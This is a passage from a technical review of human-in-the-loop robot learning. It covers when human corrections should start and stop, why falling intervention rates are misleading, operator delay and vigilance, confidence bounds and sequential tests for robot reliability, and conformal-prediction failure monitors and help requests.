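Here $B(s)$ is the value of the reference action $a_{\text{ref}}$, $\Delta A$ is the learned advantage of another action over it, and $c$ is the cost of one step. Among actions close to human ones, the robot can choose whichever works best. Every action further away counts as worse than the reference, and the penalty grows with distance.

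In the final tests, ReF-HIL succeeded 91.7% to 100% of the time. With the same demonstrations and update schedule, HIL-SERL succeeded 0% to 17% of the time, far below the perfect scores in its own paper. That paper used different tasks and a different robot, and HIL-SERL may have needed longer training here.

In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced how much of a task needs training. Their method, PARTS, starts from a vision-language-action model that can already do most of a long task. If a task has four parts and the model succeeds at three of them 95% of the time and at the last 50%, it completes the whole task in $0.95^3 \times 0.5$, or 43%, of attempts. Raising only the last part's success rate to 90% brings this to 77%. PARTS therefore freezes the model and trains small corrections to its actions in the weak parts, using a separate success signal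 for each part.

During this practice nobody corrects the robot's movements or decides when to switch between policies. People instead find the weak parts, write down what counts as success in each and record a few short demonstrations. AI coding agents then write the programs that start each correction, judge the result and reset the scene, and people review how those programs behave. When the robot was inserting earbuds into their case, a person still had to pull seated earbuds out again and check the success labels, because a seated earbud looks much like one resting on the case.

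Success at plugging in a cable rose from 50% to 95% after 29 minutes of practice. For the two-armed robot, the reported rise in complete-task success from 32% to 61% appears to be an average of two different measures. One is the success rate with the earbuds, which would have risen from 10% to 40%, and the other is the share of toy bricks sorted, which rose from 54% to 82%. Each method had 20 test attempts per task.

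### Stopping too early or too late

If human help ends too early, the robot goes back to failing nearly every time, and reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from. If help continues too long, the robot gets little practice at doing the task alone.

Liu et al. tested the effects of ending corrections too early and too late on a drawer-opening task. AutoSERL permanently switches off its corrections after the first successful attempt that needs fewer than 10 of them. When the limit was raised to 50, the corrections ended sooner and the policy learned less well. When the corrections were never switched off, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. Liu et al. attribute the decline to a growing reliance on the corrections and to false alarms, in which the system wrongly detected that the robot was stuck when it was making small, careful movements.

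The critic probably contributes to this reliance. Suppose the robot tends to reach a position from which it would succeed 30% of the time alone but 95% of the time with a helper standing by. As long as the helper is there, the critic assigns this position a high value, so training does little to steer the policy away from it. The problem becomes visible only when the help stops.

AutoSERL's stopping rule also works only under limited conditions. When Liu et al. varied a plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, they left corrections on throughout training because the number of corrections then depended partly on where the plug started. A count below 10 might have reflected only an easy starting position.

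Lin and colleagues' system regularly reserves a stretch of the attempt in which the robot must act without automated help, rather than ending that help at a single point. The stretches get longer if the robot keeps up with the demonstrated path several times in a row, and shorter if it strays too far or has to be stopped for safety. Without these trials, a system that has found a reliable helper might keep choosing it even after the policy has become just as good.

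They also compared their system with one that chose at random between the policy and the two helpers, with fixed probabilities. The random version reached 75% on moving a ring and 80% on folding a towel, while the full system reached 88% and 85%. Both versions had the unassisted stretches, so this is evidence for adjusting the help to the situation and the robot's skill, but it doesn't show how much the stretches contribute.

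Human influence can also continue after a person gives up control. Luo, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the reference action even where the robot was supposed to be free to improve. When the task was routing a two-branched cable, interventions at first fell at a similar rate with and without the penalty. After about 70 minutes, the robot trained with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time and a person still controlled 11.3% of its steps, compared with 90% and zero without it. Each version was trained only once, but the gap is large. The lunar lander and Res-HIL experiments showed the value of an imitation loss, but this result suggests that the loss should be weakened once the critic is reliable.

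### What a falling intervention rate shows

A falling intervention rate looks like a record of the robot's progress, but it depends on the person and the task as well. It can be written as

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{n\,q\,\ell}{T},$$

where $n$ is the number of mistakes per attempt that call for help, $q$ is the share of them that the person corrects, $\ell$ is the average number of steps per correction and $T$ is the length of the attempt. Very different changes can produce the same fall. With invented numbers and attempts of 100 steps:

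| What changed | Mistakes, $n$ | Share corrected, $q$ | Steps each, $\ell$ | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 90% | 15 | 27% |
| The robot improved | 0.67 | 90% | 15 | 9% |
| The starting positions got easier | 0.67 | 90% | 15 | 9% |
| The operator became lenient or tired | 2 | 30% | 15 | 9% |
| The operator got quicker at correcting | 2 | 90% | 5 | 9% |

The rate can even fall because the robot has become worse. If it wanders for longer without doing anything that prompts a takeover, $T$ rises and the rate falls.

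The operator's behaviour matters a lot in practice. HIL-SERL instructs the operator to intervene less as the policy improves, so part of the decline in its intervention rate comes from the operator following instructions. *GAINS* (2026) documents that people are inconsistent about when they intervene and proposes a learning method that allows for this.

Intervention rates from different papers can't be compared, because the rate can vary widely even when the task and final success rate are the same. In both UniIntervene studies, HIL-SERL learned to wipe a whiteboard on the same model of arm, with the same kind of 3D mouse for corrections, and the final policy succeeded 85% of the time. The person controlled 30.5% of the training steps in the first study and 63.1% in the second.

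Starting positions also vary between experiments. *Q-OIL* used a narrower range of them when real people were intervening in simulation. This was done to shorten training, but it made the attempts easier than those in the full range. In the earbud task in PARTS, the researchers saved time by resetting the scene to almost the same arrangement before each practice attempt. The robot could therefore learn corrections that suited this arrangement but not the more varied positions it reached during the full task. Su and colleagues partly overcame this by retraining on successes collected across many resets.

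Success rates recorded during training need the same caution, because they include attempts that a person rescued. If the robot succeeds 40% of the time alone and the person rescues 90% of the remaining attempts, the training curve shows $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.9$, or 94%. Luo and colleagues warn that their curve for HG-DAgger probably overstates the policy's success rate for this reason. Their result for HIL-SERL is convincing because of the 100 tests without help, which a lenient operator could not have influenced.

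Automated help lowers the human share of control even if the robot has learned nothing. With UniIntervene++, people controlled only 0.8% of the training steps, but people and software together controlled 56%. The ring task gives better evidence of learning, because Lin and colleagues tested the policy alone at several points during training. Its success rate rose from zero to 88%, while its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

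## What the human teacher can and cannot do

People who supervise a learning robot react late, get bored, and may differ in how well they steer it. The schedule that is best in theory may therefore not suit the people who have to follow it.

### Late takeovers

Suppose a robot takes ten actions a second, and its supervisor needs half a second to notice a mistake and take over. The robot carries out five more actions in that time. If action 40 pushes the memory module 1 mm off course and each later action adds another millimetre, the module is 6 mm off course when the supervisor takes over at action 46, which exceeds the tolerance of about 2 mm.

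Half a second is a quick reaction for someone supervising a robot. The fastest adult reactions take about 200 milliseconds, according to *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025), and a supervisor also has to decide whether the robot is in trouble.

The person's correction starts from 6 mm off, so it may show how to recover from there without showing what the robot should have done at action 40. The recording also contains the robot's six bad actions, 40 to 45. A penalty on the last three actions before the takeover, like the one in Res-HIL, would fall on actions 43 to 45 and miss the original mistake at action 40. A penalty on the last ten would include it but also penalize actions 36 to 39, which were fine.

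Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much lateness matters. In their model, a supervisor takes over when the robot's errors over the last $w$ steps add up to more than a threshold:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i,a_i) > \alpha .$$

If every step adds an error of 1, a supervisor with $\alpha = 2$ intervenes at the third step and one with $\alpha = 5$ at the sixth. A single large enough error makes both intervene immediately.

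In a test on a simulated humanoid, with software as the supervisor and the same amount of expert data in each condition, HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. Attempts also ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

Zhu and colleagues had people supervise simulated cars and rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). Their method learns a cost function from comparisons, treating a stretch of driving that led to a takeover as worse than one that an equally or more alert supervisor let pass. On a four-lane highway, 34% of the method's drives ended in a crash or other violation, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Some of that gain came from extra unsupervised driving, without which the figure was 50%. At an intersection, the method completed the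 turn no more often than HG-DAgger.

The supervisors sometimes delayed on purpose to see whether the car would recover. *Q-OIL* found similar behaviour when eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress had usually stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. A takeover is therefore better evidence that those steps went badly overall than that the last action was wrong.

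A separately trained critic also scored the corrections lower than the demonstrations people gave. Some of the people's actions differed from those the robot eventually learned because there was more than one good way to do the task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right.

### Watching a robot that rarely fails

As the robot improves, its supervisor has less to do. If each attempt takes ten seconds, not counting resets, a robot that fails half the time fails about every 20 seconds, while one that fails 1% of the time fails about every 17 minutes.

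*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, which is mainly about pilots, cites several studies showing that people cannot watch effectively for rare, unpredictable faults over several hours. Both experts and novices also tend to trust a reliable machine too much, a problem known as automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

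This suggests that supervision weakens as the robot improves, but the best evidence from robot teaching suggests the opposite. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and push the arm towards the right hole when necessary. Each person supervised 64 trials with either a poor robot, which was on course to succeed in 25% of trials, or a better one, which was on course to succeed in 75%.

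| | Poor robot | Better robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the person should have corrected | 48 | 16 |
| Share of those the person missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Share of good attempts the person corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People therefore let through about five failures per session with the poor robot, and about one every two sessions with the better robot. They also stepped in earlier with the better robot, unless its movements made it hard to tell where it was going. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the better robot and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt.

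These results don't rule out complacency later in training. The better robot still failed one attempt in four, which is often enough to keep people alert, whereas the vigilance research concerns machines that almost never fail. The study also compared two robots with fixed abilities, although participants believed the robots were learning, so it can't show how one person's attention changes as a robot improves. Zhu and colleagues assume that attention fades, and they raised the supervisor's target threshold during training to simulate this.

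*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so the teacher's attention might drift even while the robot is still failing regularly.

Alerts can help people supervise a robot while doing another task. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people found it hard to divide their attention between supervising a robot and classifying objects. A learned system that chose when to alert them reduced their workload and improved performance. But operators need time to get ready after an alert. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* describes studies in which drivers reacted slowly when the car asked them to take back control.

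### One person and three robots

ThriftyDAgger's user study shows how useful a robot's requests for help are to someone with other work to do. Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots that were threading rings over pegs. With the three robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching memory game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. If several robots needed help, they waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants played no game and watched all three robots throughout.

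Everyone used all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each. These are the averages:

| Method | Successes, all robots | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found | Idle steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179.4 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198.0 | – | – |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 219.5 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234.1 | 17.7 | 38.4 |

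HG-DAgger's users got only 5.1 successes, even though they could give the robots their full attention. They found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once. Some participants had no robotics experience, and all had only brief practice, so this is weaker evidence against human gating in general. HG-DAgger did much better when one experienced person trained a single robot.

Participants rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5, and both were lower with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger's users disliked the constant interruptions and felt that the robots requested help repeatedly in very similar situations. The comparison with HG-DAgger is harder to interpret, because its users rated watching continuously, while the others rated playing a card game with interruptions.

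ThriftyDAgger's users also found 58% more pairs than LazyDAgger's, mostly because they had more time to play. They spent about 365 of 626 seconds driving robots, which left 260 seconds for the game, compared with 194 for LazyDAgger's users. They found pairs a little faster too, at about 7.6 a minute compared with 6.5, perhaps because they had fewer interruptions.

Switching back and forth probably took more time than the idle times suggest. The simulator pauses until the person presses a key, so a slow return from the card game would not add idle steps, whereas real robots would have had to wait.

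Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants drove a robot for about half of the 350 steps. Each robot needed about 60 steps of help, so six such robots would need about 360, more than one person could give in that time. These robots had started from only 30 demonstrations, and one person could supervise more robots if they had a better policy.

### What people do without instructions

The Cycle-of-Learning treats the move from demonstrating to correcting to judging as natural for a teacher. Some evidence suggests that people do adapt how they teach. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), untrained people taught a simulated robot by giving it rewards. They changed how they gave rewards as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. They also used rewards to tell the robot what to do next, and they gave more praise than blame. A learner that treats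 every reward as a judgment of its last action would misinterpret some of them.

That study had people adapt their use of one kind of input, which is different from choosing when to switch to another kind. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) notes that there was little research on how novices adjust to a learner from one round of teaching to the next. Mehta and Losey's participants kept demonstrating when they could have switched to short corrections, which suggests that the robot's performance matters more to people than the number of demonstrations they have already given.

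A teacher can only adapt to what the robot has learned if the robot makes it visible. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019), the robot indicated its estimate of the right next action, in one study by gaze. This could improve both the teaching and people's understanding of the robot's abilities. It also lets the robot show its progress without asking a question. Questions can speed up learning, but people generally want some control over the exchange.

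*Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) found that novices gave much better demonstrations when the system guided them and scored their choices from 0 to 100, but the improvement showed little sign of lasting once the guidance stopped. Feedback during every session may therefore help more than a short training course before the first demonstration.

### Differences between operators

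Novices usually move the robot more slowly, make more errors and give less stable demonstrations than experts, according to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026). The interface can matter as much as experience. In *SPOT* (2026), three experienced and seven novice operators steered a humanoid through four tasks. Novices using the SPOT interface were faster on all four than experienced operators using a first-person view. For example, novices dealt with an unexpectedly dropped object in 21.3 seconds, while experienced operators took 23.9.

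People also differ in how much they intervene. Three operators in *I3L* (2026) taught an arm to hang a mug, each correcting 25 attempts in each of three rounds. The share of steps under human control, counted over all rounds so far, changed as follows:

| Operator | At the start | After three rounds | Implied average for rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 19.9% | 12.6% |
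| 3 | 16.4% | 14.7% | 13.9% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that the first figure covers round 1 and that every round had the same number of steps. If so, the operator who at first intervened twice as much as the others intervened less than operator 3 in the later rounds. A schedule that ended human help at a fixed intervention rate would have affected the three operators very differently, at least early on, although all three were teaching the same task.

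Robots also pick up an operator's habits. In October 2026, 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* ("I teach robots for 120 yuan a day") interviewed five people who collect training data in China. One of them sometimes closed the empty gripper without thinking, and the trained robot's gripper later twitched in the same way. When operators held the arms too high at the start of a recording, the robot learned to start too high.

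Operators may also filter out some of the most useful data. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, published in June 2026, describes an operator for Encord, a San Francisco startup, who can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. When he spills, he deletes the attempt. This keeps bad pouring out of the demonstrations, but it also discards mistakes he could have shown the robot how to recover from. Encord plans a centre where operators will take over remotely when robots get things wrong, which could supply some examples of recovery.

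Recorded hours and numbers of demonstrations understate how much of a person's time this work takes. One worker interviewed in China, who recorded household chores with hand-held grippers, had to produce at least three hours of valid recordings in an eight-hour shift. At that minimum, each usable hour takes about 2.7 hours of paid time. The physical strain is considerable, and the head of one data-collection team said that some members had left because the headsets made them dizzy.

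The operator whose gripper habit the robot copied works for 45 minutes and then rests for 15. HIL-SERL needed six hours of training to fit a timing belt. With those breaks, one person would need nearly eight hours to supervise that training. A second operator would add their own habits and standards to the same data.

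## Deciding when the robot may act alone

The last switch in the Cycle-of-Learning is the most dangerous one to get wrong because it removes the person altogether. Starting interventions too early gives the person more to correct, but if the person leaves too early, nobody is there when the robot jams the memory module.

### The three criteria of 2018

Waytowich and colleagues suggested three kinds of switching criterion and said that all of them needed further investigation:

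- **Performance.** Switch once the policy reaches a preset level. Alternatively, the person switches on seeing that the robot has stopped improving.
- **Availability of data.** Switch when people can't provide any more of one kind of input.
- **Advantages.** Switch when the advantage of the robot's action exceeds that of the person's.

Using up the demonstration budget may be a good reason to switch to a kind of input that takes less human effort, but it is not a reason to let the robot act alone. In the DISEIL experiments, some tasks needed several times as many demonstrations as others, so the same budget can run out at very different levels of skill. A plateau is not a sufficient reason either, since a robot stuck at 50% success has also stopped improving.

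Comparing advantages sounds more promising. In a single state, though, the comparison is simpler than it looks. If $a_R$ is the robot's action and $a_H$ the person's,

$$A(s,a_R)-A(s,a_H) = \big[Q(s,a_R)-V(s)\big]-\big[Q(s,a_H)-V(s)\big] = Q(s,a_R)-Q(s,a_H).$$

$V(s)$ cancels, so the decision depends only on the critic's estimates for the two actions. The robot's action may be rare in the critic's training data, and training pushes the policy towards actions whose value the critic overestimates.

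Take the tilted memory module again. Backing off really leads to success 60% of the time and pressing harder 10%. Five critics, each trained on a different sample of the data, might estimate these chances as follows:

| Action | Five estimates | Average | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot presses harder | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Person backs off | 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

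The averages are higher for the robot, so a system that used them would hand over control just before the robot made things worse. The last column gives a cautious lower estimate, which is reduced when the critics disagree about an action. A system that used this estimate would keep the person in control, but it would also hand over later when the robot has found an unfamiliar action that really is better. This estimate also fails if all five critics make the same mistake, which is quite possible when they learn from overlapping data.

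Even with a perfect critic, comparing advantages can help to decide who makes the next movement, but not whether the robot can work without the person. $Q(s,a_H)$ is the value of letting the person make one movement and then returning control to the robot, so the comparison would ignore the fact that the person could finish the job 95% of the time. The comparison is also relative, so it favors the robot's movement if that gives a 25% chance of success and the person's gives 20%.

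### How many successes are enough

Performance is the only one of the three that measures what the trainer wants to know. The robot must be tested without help, because ThriftyDAgger's peg-insertion policy did much worse alone than with a person available. A falling intervention rate can't replace this test, since the rate can fall for reasons unrelated to skill.

A small test can also be lucky. The usual safeguard is a lower confidence bound, the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, the 95% one-sided bound is the rate $p_L$ at which a result at least this good would happen only 5% of the time:

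$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.05 .$$

If there were no failures, this reduces to $p_L^{\,n} = 0.05$.

| Test result | Observed rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 72% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 94% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 97% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99% |

Many of the robot results in this field come from 20 attempts per task. Even if all 20 succeed, they show with 95% confidence only that the robot is at least 86% reliable. HIL-SERL's perfect scores in 100 attempts per task raise that figure to about 97%. Showing 99% reliability requires 299 attempts with no failures, or 473 with one.

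*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applied a slightly tighter version of this bound to a robot that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. With new objects on the table, none of them red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts. The lower bound on its success rate was 64.1%, so a user who needed 60% could accept the robot, although promising the observed rate of 76% would have been too optimistic. In simulation, the researchers calculated 100 bounds for each of five tasks, using 40 attempts per bound. Depending on the task, 90% to 97% of the bounds held, close to the intended 95%.

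The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same throughout and that attempts are independent. The light can change if the sun sets during a test, and attempts are not independent if the tester repeats a few starting positions. Suppose a tester uses four positions five times each, and the policy does nearly the same thing every time from a given position. Then 20 successes are little more evidence than four, which give a bound of only 47%.

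### Testing until the robot passes

Suppose a trainer requires 20 successes in 20 trials. A robot with a true success rate of 86% has a 5% chance of passing. After each failure, the trainer might practise with the robot some more and test it again. If the practice makes no difference, the chance of at least one pass in ten tests is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If the robot does pass, the trainer will wrongly conclude that it has improved.

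One correction is to divide the permitted error among the tests. With ten tests planned, each may have a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing the robot, which requires 36 successes in a row instead of 20. This correction wastes trials if the robot is clearly good or clearly bad.

A sequential test lets the trainer look at the result after every attempt. To show that a robot is more than 90% reliable, start with a score of 1. Multiply it by 1.1 after each success and by 0.1 after each failure, and pass the robot if the score reaches 20. (The multipliers are the ratios of 99% to 90% and of 1% to 10%, so the test is most sensitive to a robot that is 99% reliable.) If the robot is only 90% reliable, the average multiplier is

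$$0.9 \times 1.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1 ,$$

so the score is like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. The trainer can therefore stop at any time without raising the risk of a wrong pass above 5%. A robot that never fails passes after 32 attempts, compared with 29 for a test of fixed length. One failure raises the requirement to 56 successes. The score has to restart whenever the policy changes, and testing many versions still gives many chances of a lucky pass.

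Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a sequential test called STEP for a related problem, deciding which of two policies is better. The user sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted error evenly over them. Before the trials begin, a program works out which pairs of success counts would justify stopping after each trial. It marks as many stopping points as it can while keeping the total chance of a wrong verdict within the limit. When the two policies perform similarly, STEP is more efficient than tests like the scoring game, which allow for unlimited trials, because its maximum is fixed in advance.

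On a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded 56% of the time and a later version 92%. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each policy to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed, whereas the researchers had run 50. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. A policy for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68 of 100 trials in one setting and 59 of 100 in another with more frequent clutter, and none of the methods could reach a conclusion. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if those were the true rates, STEP would need a maximum of about 500 trials per setting.

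*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) later extended these tests to measures other than success or failure, and *AnyRank* (2026) extended them to ranking more than two policies. Partial credit is useful for comparing policies but less useful for deciding whether one may run alone, since a module that is three-quarters inserted doesn't work.

### Ready on average, or ready now

All of these tests average over the situations they include, and two robots with the same average can need very different supervision. One inserts the module 94% of the time from every starting position. The other succeeds 99% of the time when the module is straight in the gripper and 49% when it is tilted, which happens in one attempt in ten. Its average is also 94%, but it could safely do nine-tenths of the work alone if something warned a person about the tilted modules.

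*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests whether a policy's uncertainty could provide that warning. It measures uncertainty at the start of each attempt and compares the average for each task with the policy's success rate on that task. It mainly uses a rank correlation, which is −1 if success always falls as uncertainty rises. Even a correlation of −1 would show only that tasks with higher uncertainty have lower success rates, not how much lower. Uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3 would give −1 whether the success rates were 99%, 98% and 97% or 90%, 50% and 10%. Someone still has to run attempts at each level of uncertainty to find out when the robot needs help.

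### Detecting a failure in progress

A monitor can also track the attempt itself and raise an alarm. Most recent monitors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past examples to guarantee an error rate.

For example, an operator could run the robot until it has succeeded 19 times, record the highest warning score in each success, and set the alarm just above the largest of these 19 scores. If the next successful attempt is comparable with these, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so the chance that it ranks first and sets off a false alarm is one in 20.

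The guarantee covers successful attempts only. It says nothing about how many failures the monitor will catch, because no failures went into the calculation.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a monitor of this kind called FAIL-Detect. It learns what observations and actions look like in successful attempts, and its alarm threshold changes during an attempt. Its best warning scores reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that don't.

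A monitor that catches 60% of failures and raises no alarm on 90% of successes has a balanced accuracy of 75%. If the robot fails 100 times in 1,000 attempts, this monitor catches 60 failures, misses 40 and raises 90 false alarms. Unnoticed failures fall from 10% of attempts to 4%, a worthwhile reduction, but a person responding to the alarms would find nothing wrong three times out of five.

A failure detector also needs to be fast. STAC, an earlier method, compares 256 predicted actions at every step. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's best score, and usually raised the alarm only after a successful attempt would have finished.

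The guarantee also depends on new attempts resembling the old ones. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, alarm levels based on the ordinary setting flagged most attempts, including successful ones. Even when the robot succeeded, it moved more slowly and jerkily than before. Alarm levels based on successes in the new setting worked better, but somebody has to supervise the robot while it collects those successes.

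Newer monitors face similar limits. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its alarm level using successful runs of tasks the system has already seen, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to a new task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant alarm level, because one tied to elapsed time makes little sense when attempts differ greatly in length.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the monitor for changed conditions. They reran the vision-language-action model with distracting objects and reworded instructions, then used these attempts to train the monitor and set its alarm. Detection improved on two real-robot policies and in simulation.

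For one real-robot policy, SAFECAST had a lower F1 score than an alarm that always sounds would have had. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. SAFECAST scored 0.54 and the older monitor 0.41, while the constant alarm would have scored 0.73. A constant alarm does well when most attempts fail, and its score here implies that about 58% did. The monitors' scores are averages over many alarm settings, including poor ones, so a well-chosen setting may do better. For the other real-robot policy, SAFECAST scored 0.81 and the constant alarm 0.77.

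### Asking for help at a chosen error rate

A robot that can detect when it is uncertain about what to do can ask for help before anything goes wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which applies conformal prediction to a robot whose plans come from a language model.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo has a language model list up to four possible next steps, then adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold. If one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

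The system sets the threshold using examples, typically 400, for which people have marked the right answer. For a target of 85%, it chooses a threshold that keeps the right option in roughly 85% of cases, with a small margin in case the examples are unrepresentative. For tasks with several steps, it uses the lowest probability that the model assigned to a right answer at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

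KnowNo guarantees that the robot and the person together will succeed at the chosen rate, but it doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. When an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks but asked for help in 92% of them. Without help it completed 38%. Even with a poor planner, KnowNo can meet the target by having the robot ask more often, so meeting it isn't evidence that the robot can work alone.

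Ren and colleagues assume that the person answers correctly, that new situations come from the same mix as the examples, and that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. The last assumption failed in an office kitchen, where a mobile robot with a target success rate of 85% chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the guarantee also holds only on average. A robot that succeeds in 95% of easy situations and 45% of hard ones meets an 85% target if four in five situations are easy.

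Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, removed the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system samples ten possible movements from the policy, predicts what each would lead to and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, and one of its options is "none of the above". Conformal prediction again decides which options survive:

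| What survives | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| Several options | Asks what the person meant |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the person to take over, and learns from the correction |

This separates cases where the robot doesn't know what the person wants from cases where it can't do it. Answering a question takes a moment, while a takeover requires someone at the controls. In the block-insertion task, people intervened for 5% of the steps, compared with 6% under HG-DAgger and 26% under EnsembleDAgger. The difference from HG-DAgger was larger for placing a cup (6% against 10%) and in simulation (about 6% against 20%). Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step of intervention, and HG-DAgger's figures leave out the time its operator spent watching.

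The new guarantee holds only if the descriptions match what would really happen. It would fail if a prediction showed a half-seated module as fully seated.

An unsure robot should not always call for help, because the call wastes time if the person can't do anything about the problem. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* bases the decision partly on whether help is likely to improve progress and on the operator's expertise.

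### Thirteen hours of espresso

RECAP provides the best-known example of a long-running learned policy. Amin and colleagues used it to train a robot that made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. The case for using RECAP rests on these runs and on success rates of 90% or more in most of the formal tests.

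A drink counted as a success if the robot finished within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee. If every attempt took the full 200 seconds, the robot would make 234 attempts in 13 hours, and at a 90% success rate, about 23 of them would fail. The length of the run therefore shows that the robot could keep working for hours, but it could still have failed some attempts.

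Even 234 successes without a failure would put the lower bound at 98.7%. That figure assumes independent attempts, but drinks made in succession on one machine share the same beans, lighting and camera positions. A long run is a good way to find problems that build up, such as an overheating motor or coffee grounds collecting under the filter holder, but not problems that come with a different machine, a moved grinder or a customer who reaches across the counter. Fifty drinks in each of five cafés would be better evidence of how the robot will perform in a sixth café than 250 drinks in one.

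The system also still relied on people to judge its attempts and reset the scene. A robot may need a person to evaluate its work even when it can do a task, such as making coffee, without help.

### What a failure costs

A success rate of 90% may be fine for coffee and unacceptable for motherboards. Suppose supervision costs $c_H$ per attempt and a failure costs $c_F$. If the success rate is $p_H$ with supervision and $p_R$ without, leaving the robot alone is cheaper when

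$$p_R > p_H - \frac{c_H}{c_F} .$$

With supervision at $1 per attempt and a supervisor who prevents practically every failure, this gives:

| Cost of a failure | Success rate needed | Attempts without a failure to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 80% | 14 |
| $100 | 99% | 299 |
| $10,000 | 99.99% | 29,956 |

The lower bound on the robot's success rate, not just the observed rate, has to exceed the threshold. A robot that has succeeded in all 20 trials could therefore work alone where a failure would make a $5 mess, but not where it would ruin a $100 motherboard.

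Nobody is likely to run the test in the last row on a physical robot. When failures are that expensive, reducing their cost makes more sense than trying to prove that they won't happen. With a limit on the gripper's force, a failure might leave a module that somebody has to reinsert instead of a cracked motherboard, which would move the task up the table. If the cost can't be reduced, the person should stay with the robot.

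Most difficult tasks are in this position today. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), even the most capable manipulation policies fall well short of human reliability, and failures during deployment are often irreversible.

The same ratio can set the threshold for requesting help during an attempt. If a call costs $1 and reliably prevents a $100 failure, the robot should ask whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1%. ThriftyDAgger instead budgets requests without accounting for the cost of a failure. The threshold should also differ between kinds of failure. A robot might reasonably accept a ten times higher chance of dropping a module on the bench than of pressing down on a crooked one, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends separate calibration for decisions with different costs.

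### When to take control back

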